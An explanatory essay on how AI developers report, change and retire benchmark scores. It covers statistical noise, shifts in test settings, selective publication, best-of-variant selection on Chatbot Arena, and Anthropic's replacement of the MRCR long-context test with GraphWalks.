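# When AI developers retire benchmarks on which their newest models do worse

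## How developers publish test scores and how a test disappears

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. MMLU, long among the best known, is a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the selection of benchmarks changes from release to release. A developer retires a benchmark when it stops running the test or stops publishing scores it used to publish, with or without an announcement. Many benchmarks deserve to be retired because they become less useful over time. But a developer sometimes drops one after its newest model has scored worse than the model before, and outsiders then struggle to know whether the company dropped the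 test because it was flawed or because the result was bad.

### Who picks the tests and who reads the scores

A launch announcement usually includes a short headline table of scores. The developer gives a fuller account in the system card, a document published with the model that reports its capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8 and describes the evaluations the company ran before release. System cards are long; the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The public also learns about outside testing mostly from system cards, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that they often give little detail about the methods.

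Developers mostly choose which tests to report. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. By custom, almost all leading developers report a few of the same general capability tests, but custom has little effect on which safety tests they report. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, tabulates the public safety and fairness benchmarks that developers reported for seven prominent models. Most of the cells are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the benchmarks.

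Developers can do more than choose which existing tests to report. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that the partners did not disclose the arrangement until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. *The Benchmark Trap* also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

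Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, observe that policymakers and users mostly rely on the test results in a model's documentation instead of running their own tests, partly because reading results needs no computing power. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, also include funders and journalists among the readers. They point out that the EU's AI Act now requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk to test those models according to standardised protocols. Many of these readers want to compare a new model with an older one, which requires results from the same test on both. A firm with software built on last year's model needs to know whether the new one is worse at anything the software depends on, and a regulator needs to know whether a risk has grown.

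Dave and colleagues built a simulation of this market that includes an assumption relevant to retiring benchmarks. They set each company's published score on a test to the highest it has ever measured, so the published score can rise but never fall. This is their guess at how companies report, and the simulation does not test it. In practice, developers do sometimes publish a decline.

### Regression, saturation, contamination and validity

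A regression is a lower score for a new model than for its predecessor on the same test under comparable settings. Test settings are everything around the model that affects its score: prompts, tools, software, token limits (how much text the model may read or write) and reasoning effort. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a LessWrong post, cites a published example from a standard test of social bias. Accuracy on the questions that have an answer fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent Claude versions, as the model increasingly replied that it could not determine the answer. The measured bias stayed close to zero.

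A test is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU is the usual example, with several models above 90%. The practical maximum may also be below 100%, because some questions contain errors. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU's questions.

Akhtar and colleagues measure a test's saturation by taking the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, dividing it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a number R, and computing exp(−R²). The result is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 came out at 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. That threshold is easy to reach because their default treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, which inflates the uncertainty.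 On a 500-question test, a leader at 90% and a fifth-placed model at about 84% would give a result of about 0.7. When they used the full n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. A developer's claim that a test is saturated therefore depends a good deal on how saturation is measured.

Contamination occurs when a test's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, which can let the model answer from memory. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warned that the training data of large models probably included tasks from SWE-bench, a programming test, because those tasks come from public code repositories.

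Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. San Joaquin and colleagues give the example of needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must find one fact planted in a very long text. Many real uses require a model to find several facts and reason over them, so a perfect score on these tests can overstate how well it handles long documents.

### Ways a result leaves the record

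A test can vanish completely, or it can stay under the same name while the old and new figures stop being comparable.

| What the developer does | What a reader can still compare |
|---|---|
| Omits the test without comment | Older models with one another; the new model only if an outsider runs the test |
| Announces that it is withdrawing the test | The same, and the reader can also check the stated reason |
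| Replaces the test with a different one | The new model with any older model the developer also ran on the replacement |
| Changes the subset of tasks or the metric | Scores from after the change; earlier ones only if someone rescores them |
| Merges several categories into one figure | The combined figure, if the old categories allow the same calculation |
| Changes the test settings | Models run under the new settings; across the change, model and set-up both differ |
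| Moves the result from the headline table to an appendix | Everything, provided the reader looks there |

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found in August 2026 that the leading models it surveyed, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, had no reported scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, but there were no current frontier scores to compare these with. A comparison was still possible on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, where Sarvam-105B scored 81.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6. Agarwal and Jain think saturation explains many of the missing scores, but they don't assume it explains all of them. A missing score may mean that nobody ran the test, that the developer ran it but didn't publish the result, that the developer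 left it out for strategic reasons, or that the test did not apply.

When a developer announces that it has stopped using a test, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, outsiders can at least examine its argument. If it replaces the test instead, as Anthropic did with the long-context test MRCR, outsiders can't directly compare new models with older ones unless the developer runs the older models on the new test too. The same is true when a developer revises a test. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that it had updated its multi-turn safety evaluations to match evolving threats, and that overall performance was comparable to Sonnet 4.6. That comparison is informative only if Anthropic also ran Sonnet 4.6 on the updated version.

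Changing which tasks count can move scores substantially even when no model changes. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) removed the tasks they judged faulty from Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, and average performance rose by 9.6%. Merging categories into one average can hide a regression without changing any tasks. If a model scores 95 and 85 in two categories and its successor scores 99 and 81, both average 90, and the four-point drop in the second category no longer shows.

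Settings and counting rules are harder to spot. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some requests related to biology and computer security, so the testing company Vals AI let weaker Claude models take over when it did. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with that help and 79.03% if every task that needed it counts as a failure. On SRE Bench, the score drops from 22.90% to 10.69%. Both ways of counting are defensible, but readers need to know which one produced a score, and developers do not always provide this kind of detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a published reporting standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details only inconsistently.

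Moving a benchmark to an appendix can cause researchers to overlook it, even though its scores are still published. To identify the tests that leading developers treat as important, Wang and colleagues took benchmarks from the headline tables of five release reports and kept those that appeared in at least two. A benchmark that several companies had moved to an appendix would have dropped off their list.

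### Falling behind oneself, trailing a rival, standing still

Accusations that developers bury bad results often conflate three kinds of bad result. Only one kind, a regression, involves a new model doing worse than the developer's own earlier one. Whether a score is a regression depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Anthropic presented Opus 5 as the successor to Opus 4.8, and said in the same document that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release. Opus 5 would therefore have regressed on a test if it scored below Opus 4.8, but not if it scored below only Fable 5.

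Sarvam-105B scored 78.7 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, some 15 points behind the best of the leading models, but every Sarvam model could still be better than the last. Comparisons between companies are also less reliable than those within one, because each company chooses its own settings.

When a new model only matches its predecessor on a test, scores on that test have stopped improving. Akhtar and colleagues call the test saturated if the top models cluster near the highest attainable score. If they cluster lower down, the paper calls it stagnation, and a better model may still score higher. A plateau is therefore a fair reason to retire a test if it occurs at 97%, but a weak one at 40%. Saturation is also hard to claim when a new model does much worse than the old one, say by ten points under the same settings, because the test is still separating models.

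### Tests where a high score is the bad news

Developers hope to do well on most tests, including those of bias or resistance to misuse. On tests of dangerous capability, however, a high score can mean extra safeguards or a delayed launch, because frontier developers, as Dave and colleagues note, have tied their deployment decisions to capability thresholds. These tests measure, for example, how much a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or how far it could carry out AI research by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers both.

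When a test measures risk, the incentive is reversed. A company welcomes a score below the predecessor's and might prefer to omit a higher one. It also has less reason to push the model to its best performance, and the resulting score can be far too low. When OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of its measures of risk from autonomous models, it noted that GPT-4's score on the smaller SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around the model. A careless reader could find the lower figure reassuring.

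Saturation also means something different for tests of dangerous skills. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. Dropping a saturated test of school subjects does little harm, but once a model has passed every available test of a dangerous skill, nobody can use those tests to show that it is below a danger threshold, and somebody has to build a harder one.

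The reversal is only partial, because some dangerous skills are also commercially valuable. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. Because customers pay for security work, that statement can serve as both a risk finding and an advertisement.

### Ordinary reasons for dropping a test

Most reasons for retiring a test have nothing to do with a disappointing result. Besides saturation, the most common is probably that some of the tasks are broken, with a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a grader that rejects correct work. A task audit reviews a benchmark's individual tasks to find such faults. Wang and colleagues automated one with Claude Opus 4.7, ran it over 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and found major faults in 25.7%. The true share may well be lower, because only 58% of an earlier version's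 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 closely matched repairs the benchmark's maintainers had made independently, though the maintainers' list was not exhaustive. The faults are also spread very unevenly. The audit found them in 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, but in 137 of 500 sampled from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

Limits on staff and computing also matter. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that they lacked research staff for some evaluations and that designing new ones took a lot of time.

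Sometimes a change to the product makes an old test unsuitable. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 behind classifiers that refused certain prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a score could reflect the performance of both models. Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions as a result.

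Developers themselves say that embarrassment plays a part in what they report. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten representatives of commercial and non-profit developers about reporting on social impacts such as bias and energy use. Several companies had reported these impacts in less detail over successive releases. One interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only if they help adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Another, asked about environmental impact, said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" and so report nothing. Ten interviews about social impacts cannot show how often developers leave out coding or reasoning scores for the same reasons.

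## How chance, test settings and selection change a record of scores

A new model can score lower than its predecessor on a test without being worse at the work the test represents. Scores vary by chance because every benchmark has a limited number of tasks and most models answer somewhat differently each time. They also change when a developer changes the test settings. It therefore makes sense to check whether the model got worse before asking why a company dropped a test after a poor result.

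### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a model solves tasks of a certain kind with probability p, and a benchmark contains n of them. The model's score will vary from one set of n tasks to another. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the typical size of that variation, and about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of p.

Anthropic reported in its system card that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.6% on the science test GPQA Diamond. Opus 4.7 had scored 94.2%. The test has 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which is about 2.4 points here. The drop of 0.6 points, roughly one question, is a quarter of that, so it is not evidence that Opus 4.8 is worse at science.

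Anthropic averaged these scores over 25 runs for Opus 4.8 and 10 for Opus 4.7. Averaging reduces the noise from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, but not the uncertainty from having only 198 questions. With the questions held fixed, the standard error of the difference between the models is at most about 0.6 points, and probably much less, because models at this level answer most of the questions correctly every time. So Opus 4.8 may do slightly worse on these particular questions, but the scores don't show that it would do worse on another 198 like them.

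Counting repeated attempts as if they were separate tasks can understate the error. Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line work, has 89 tasks, and Opus 4.8 attempted each one five times and scored 74.6%. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points if n is the 445 attempts and 4.6 points if n is the 89 tasks. The right figure lies in between, and is close to 4.6 if the model tends to solve a given task either every time or never. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, notes that standard errors that allow for this kind of repetition can be more than three times those that ignore it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Messing (2026), which found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

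Some developers report the uncertainty in their scores. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5.5, it gave a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, and it treated the 29.0% it measured for Opus 5 as matching the 30.0% on the public leaderboard. A developer that attributes a one-point drop to noise should do the same for a one-point gain.

Comparing two totals also wastes information when both models took the same test. Both will solve the easy tasks and both will fail the hardest ones. Those tasks say nothing about which model is better, but they still add to the standard errors above. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question instead. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard method is McNemar's test. Take a benchmark of 500 tasks with these results:

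| | New model solves the task | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model solves the task | 370 | 30 |
| Old model fails | 18 | 82 |

The old model scores 80.0% and the new one 77.6%, a drop of 2.4 points. The models agree on 452 tasks, and McNemar's test uses only the other 48, of which 30 favour the old model and 18 the new one. If neither model is better, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either one, as in 48 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is (30 − 18)²/(30 + 18) = 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. An exact calculation gives a probability of about 0.11 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. For a split of 32 to 16, the probability would have been about 0.03.

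Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference to 1.4 points, from 2.6 if the two scores are treated as independent. The result still isn't significant, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 0.3. It would therefore be wrong to announce either that the new model is worse or that it is no worse. Averaging over repeated answers can narrow the interval further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, a single score has a standard error of about 4 points, while pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error of a difference to 1 or 2 points.

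Outsiders can run McNemar's test only if the developer publishes results for each task. The Opus 4.8 system card gives only the totals for GPQA Diamond. Miller suggests that developers at least publish the differences between pairs of models with their paired standard errors, which would be enough for most purposes.

A long list of benchmarks will usually contain some apparent regressions. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one on 20 tests, and each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by chance alone. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Someone who picks the worst result from a system card and tests only that one for significance will therefore find too many regressions.

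### Settings that create or remove a regression

DeepSearchQA has 900 research questions that each require a model to search the web and compile a complete list of answers. Its main score, F1, combines the share of all correct answers that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had scored below Opus 4.6 on this test. The figures appear in *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), an outside translator's Chinese edition of Anthropic's system card. In May, Anthropic retested both models under different settings for the Opus 4.8 card, and Opus 4.7 scored above Opus 4.6.

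| Where Anthropic reported it | Settings | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 card | Up to 10 million tokens; compaction at 50,000 tokens for Opus 4.6 and at 200,000 for Opus 4.7 | 91.3 ± 1.6 | 89.1 ± 1.8 | −2.2 |
| Opus 4.8 card | Up to 1 million tokens; no compaction | 88.7 ± 1.8 | 89.4 ± 1.8 | +0.7 |

Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the model can continue past the limit of what it can read at once. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that older models scored slightly lower than before because it had dropped compaction and used the smaller token budget. That fits the 2.6-point drop for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 gained 0.3 points.

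Neither difference is strong evidence of a real change. The margins are about two standard errors wide, so the original 2.2-point drop has a standard error of about 1.2 points if the scores are treated as independent. The drop is suggestive but falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. (The fall on the long-context test MRCR in the same card is far too large to be chance.) The later gain of 0.7 points has a standard error of about 1.3, so it could easily be chance. The choice of measure also matters. In the original results, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 effectively tied on the share of questions they got fully correct, at 80.6% and 80.7%. The F1 score fell mainly because Opus 4.7 got more questions completely wrong, 7.0% against 5.0%.

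In a blog review at the time, *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi described the DeepSearchQA result as a small regression. This was a fair reading of the published scores, but the two models had not run under the same settings. The comparison in the Opus 4.8 card is cleaner because the settings were the same, though someone who runs very long searches with compaction may care more about the earlier result. Opus 4.7 was probably about as good as Opus 4.6 on this test, and perhaps a little worse when both had a large token budget, which the newer card doesn't show.

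Settings can also make a new model look much better than it is. On OSWorld, a test in which a model operates a computer by mouse and keyboard, Opus 4.7 scored 78.0% in its own card and 82.8% in the next one. Anthropic explained that it had fixed a bug in the zoom tool and raised the limit on tokens per turn from 16,000 to 128,000. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, and Anthropic compared this with the new score for Opus 4.7, which gave a gain of 0.6 points. If it had used the old score, the gain would have appeared to be 5.4 points, and nearly all of it would have come from the changed settings.

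The token limit for the older model had an even larger effect on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems. Opus 4.7 scored 69.3%. MathArena, an outside group, had measured Opus 4.6 at 47.0% with a limit of 120,000 thinking tokens, and Anthropic got 51.9% when it copied those settings. With no limit and at high effort, Opus 4.6 scored 66.2%. The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is therefore 22, 17 or 3 points, depending on which Opus 4.6 score one uses.

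Sometimes a developer can't keep the settings constant. DRACO, a test of long research reports, uses another AI model to grade the answers, and the main grader in the original paper, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 instead. It warned that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same. Its scores can therefore be compared with one another but not with those in the paper.

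The remedy in all these cases is to run the old model under the new settings. Anthropic did this for OSWorld when it updated the software around the model for the Opus 4.7 card. Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% with the old software and 72.6% with the new, so the update alone does not explain Opus 4.7's gain of about five points.

### Publishing only the gains

A table of accurate scores can still mislead if the developer chose which scores to include after seeing them. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a new model and its predecessor, and the changes in score follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the tests on which the new model gained, the table will show an improvement even though the true average change is zero.

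On average, ten tests qualify. The mean of the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, so the published gains average 3 × 0.80, or about 2.4 points. A reader who treated those ten gains as a fair sample would calculate a standard error of about 0.6 points and conclude with great confidence that the new model was better.

When the true average change, μ, isn't zero, the same calculation gives a mean published gain of μ + σφ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ). Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

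| True average change (points) | Tests published out of 20 | Mean published gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | about 6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.4 |
| +3 | about 17 | 3.9 |

A model that got worse on average would still appear to gain almost two points. The published averages differ much less than the true averages do. The number of published tests is a better clue, but readers can use it only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

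How much harm this does depends on what causes the 3-point spread. If it is all noise, the published gains and the hidden losses would both disappear in a rerun. If it reflects real changes in the models, the published gains are real, but some customers will run into the hidden losses.

I expect few developers to be this selective. Anthropic, for example, published the drop on DeepSearchQA and another on the web-search test BrowseComp, from 83.7% for Opus 4.6 to 79.3% for Opus 4.7. More realistically, a developer might publish everything except its worst result. With 20 tests and the same assumptions, the worst change is on average a drop of 5.6 points. Leaving it out raises the average change by only 0.3 points, but hides the drop from people who depended on the skill tested.

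The worst of 20 results is also likely to exaggerate the true decline, because chance probably lowered the new model's score on that test. A developer that calls such a result a fluke may be partly right. It can check by running the test again, ideally with new tasks, and publish the second result whether or not it is better.

### Choosing the best of several variants

Selection can begin before a developer has any scores to publish. Developers often finish training with several candidate versions of a model. If they choose the one with the highest score on a noisy test, part of that score is luck. Suppose the candidates are equally good and their scores vary independently with standard deviation s. On average, the highest score will exceed their true level by about 0.56s with two candidates, 1.54s with ten, and 2.0s with 27.

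*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, and 100 points about 64%. The study combined records of two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

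The researchers found that the Arena let some companies test many private variants at once, without having to publish the scores of those they did not release. From January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. A separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. But they couldn't see the final scores of the private variants, so they couldn't measure how much any company gained.

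They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and a small experiment. In the simulation, the scores of a model's variants varied around an average of 1200, and the developer kept the variant with the highest score. Testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points. The paper is inconsistent here, because its summary of the same results gives about 100 points for only ten variants.

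Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and choosing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, while choosing the best of 27 would add about 22. Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing among them can add more. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

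Choosing and releasing a version that really is better is ordinary product development. The problems are that part of the score comes from luck and that other companies had fewer attempts. "The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a further advantage. Each private variant collects prompts from Arena users, and submitting three variants instead of one raised the submitter's share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

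The Arena's operators, LMArena, disputed parts of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected to the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more, saying that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. They are right that a simulation can't establish what happened on the real leaderboard, and the paper's main text makes a weaker claim of 50 points. They also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, and said that open models made up 40.9%. This looks like a disagreement about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those whose developers release only the trained weights. Their estimates of the two groups' shares of Arena data, 8.9% and 29.7%, add up to 38.6%, which is close to the operators' figure.

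The operators' reply is weaker on the central point. They said that their policy stops companies from simply reporting their highest test score, because "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Software developer Simon Willison quoted this on his weblog and objected that a company can still submit dozens of models, release whichever scores highest and quietly withdraw the rest. I think he is right. The rule prevents a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use, but it doesn't remove the luck from the chosen model's score. Counting only votes cast after the company had chosen the model would remove it.

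The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. This is a reason to check its claims about unfair treatment carefully, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of choosing the best of several noisy scores. The paper recommends that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants a company can test at once.

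Selection usually has less effect on a fixed benchmark than on the Arena. Two near-identical variants that answer the same questions will mostly make the same mistakes, so testing both gives a developer little extra chance of a lucky score. On the Arena, they face different prompts and voters. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before a published lead would no longer hold up, given how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Since outsiders can't observe how similar a company's private variants are, the method gives a range of answers and can't show how many variants the company tested.

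Yang and Chen applied ordinary significance tests to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be significant even if developers had tested no hidden variants, so hidden variants were a secondary problem. Moving up or down one place is therefore usually no evidence of a real difference between models. The leaderboard may still separate strong models from weak ones, since neighbours in a crowded ranking are bound to be close. Of the three significant leads, one would no longer be significant if the developer had tested three or more variants, while another remained significant under every correction they tried.

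Taking the highest score can also be the cautious choice, because it guards against underestimating a dangerous skill. Anthropic ran its automated tests of biological and chemical risk on several snapshots of Opus 4.7 from different stages of training, including versions without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. But the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so a company that tested fewer snapshots of its next model could record a lower risk score even if that model were just as capable.

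## Replacing one test with another: Anthropic's long-context scores

Chance or a change of settings could explain many of the drops discussed so far, but not easily the drop in Anthropic's scores on MRCR v2, which tests how well a model keeps track of what is in a very long text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% in February 2026, and Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% in April. Anthropic published the lower score, and one of its staff explained publicly that the company was phasing out the test in favour of GraphWalks. By late May, the system card for Opus 4.8 included only GraphWalks. Anthropic had run both tests on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so outsiders can check the explanation.

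### What a model has to do in each test

MRCR stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. Vodrahalli and colleagues proposed the test in 2024, and Anthropic uses a public version from OpenAI. The model reads a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. For example, the user might ask for a poem on the same topic eight times and get eight different poems, scattered through the conversation. At the end, the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the fourth.

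The score is the average similarity between the model's text and the correct item, so a wrong poem can still earn a little credit. Anthropic uses the hardest version, with eight identical requests, at two lengths. The 256K prompts contain 128,000 to 256,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about the length of a long novel. The 1M prompts contain 524,000 to 1,024,000. Picking one of the eight items at random would find the right one 12.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.8% at the shorter length, so it did no better than guessing.

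GraphWalks, which also comes from OpenAI, fills the prompt with a list of one-way links between points called nodes. A tiny version might have five links: a→b, a→c, b→d, c→d and c→e. Breadth-first search (BFS) problems ask for every node that is a given number of steps from a starting node. The nodes two steps from a are d and e. To find them, the model has to follow the links that leave a, then the links that leave b and c, so each step depends on the one before. Parents problems ask for every node that links directly to a given one. The parents of d are b and c. In the real test, the node names are strings of hexadecimal digits, and the list of links can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens. Answers are scored by F1, as on DeepSearchQA.

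GraphWalks also had faults, which Anthropic described and fixed in the Opus 4.6 card. The original BFS instructions didn't make clear whether the model should list nodes exactly two steps away or all nodes up to two steps away. In the tiny example, a model that took the second reading would answer b, c, d and e and get an F1 of 67% instead of 100%. The published scoring formula also gave zero to a model that correctly answered that no nodes qualified, as was the case in many problems. Anthropic rewrote the instructions and the formula, and corrected 24 answer keys in the shorter parents problems.

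### Sixteen weeks of scores

In a chart caption in the February card, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 state of the art in long-context comprehension as measured by MRCR. At 256K, the model led GPT-5.2 by about 22 points, even on OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2.

On 7 April, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it gave only to selected partners. The card's long-context section covers only GraphWalks and does not explain why MRCR is absent. Nine days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a card that included both tests.

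| System card (2026) | MRCR, 256K | MRCR, 1M | GraphWalks BFS | GraphWalks parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 91.9 | 78.3 | 38.7 | 72.0 |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | not reported | not reported | 80.0 | 97.7 |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April | 59.2 | 32.2 | 58.6 | 75.1 |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | not reported | not reported | 77.0 | 91.3 |

The GraphWalks columns combine problems of two lengths, 256K and 1M. Anthropic began reporting the two lengths separately in the Opus 4.8 card, so the last row averages them. Averaging also exactly reproduces the earlier combined figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so readers can still compare the new scores with the old ones.

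Opus 4.7 had regressed on MRCR and had also fallen behind GPT-5.4, for which Anthropic reported 79.3% at 256K and 36.6% at 1M. At 256K, Opus 4.7 trailed GPT-5.4 by 20 points, whereas ten weeks earlier the newest Opus model had led OpenAI's model by more than 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.1%, level with Opus 4.7.

The model's lower long-context score was not part of a general decline. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database, gives it 157 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 156 for the Opus model released on 5 February.

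Customers who read only the launch announcement could easily have missed the regression. In it, Anthropic called Opus 4.7 "a direct upgrade". Its advice for people switching from Opus 4.6 covered two changes that affect how many tokens the model uses, but did not mention weaker retrieval from long texts. The MRCR scores were in the 231-page system card.

### The reasons for preferring GraphWalks

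Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, explained the reasons in replies on X, where he posts as bcherny, around the launch of Opus 4.7. He called MRCR "a bad eval" and wrote that Anthropic had kept it in the card for "scientific honesty" but had been slowly phasing it out. He objected that the test adds many distractors to trick the model, which he said is not how people use long contexts. He also said that Anthropic cares more about applied work with long texts than about retrieving single planted items ("needles"), and that GraphWalks is a better measure of such work. According to Cherny, Anthropic had left MRCR out of Mythos Preview's card for the same reasons and would leave it out of future models' cards.

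The first reason is a weak argument for GraphWalks. Nobody asks a model to read half a million tokens of hexadecimal strings, and every irrelevant link in the list is also a distractor. Near-identical items do occur in real work. A coding agent may read the same file five times while editing it and then need the latest version, and a lawyer may need to know what the third draft of a clause said. MRCR exaggerates this problem, but Anthropic itself had chosen the variant with the most near-identical items.

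The second reason is better. San Joaquin and colleagues made a similar complaint about simpler needle tests, and following links from node to node resembles tracing which functions call which in a large program. But only half of GraphWalks involves following links this way. In the other half, the parents problems, the model looks for every line that ends in a particular string, which is mostly retrieval. Cherny also dismissed MRCR as needle retrieval, but Anthropic had said in the Opus 4.6 card that, unlike simple needle searches, MRCR measured comprehension and precise sequential reasoning. Anthropic repeated this in the Opus 4.7 card, at about the time of Cherny's remark.

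To find out whether GraphWalks is the better signal, someone could measure how well a dozen models work with real codebases and long documents, and see which test predicts the results better. Cherny said only that Anthropic had seen Opus 4.7 do very well on long-context code internally, and gave no figures. Some early users agreed with him. In the reactions thezvi collected, one person reported working without trouble on code with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens in context, and another said Opus 4.7 was the first model to consistently understand an unpublished 160-kilobyte story. That story is probably about 40,000 tokens long, well short of where Anthropic's MRCR prompts begin. A handful of volunteered reports also can't show that one model is better than another.

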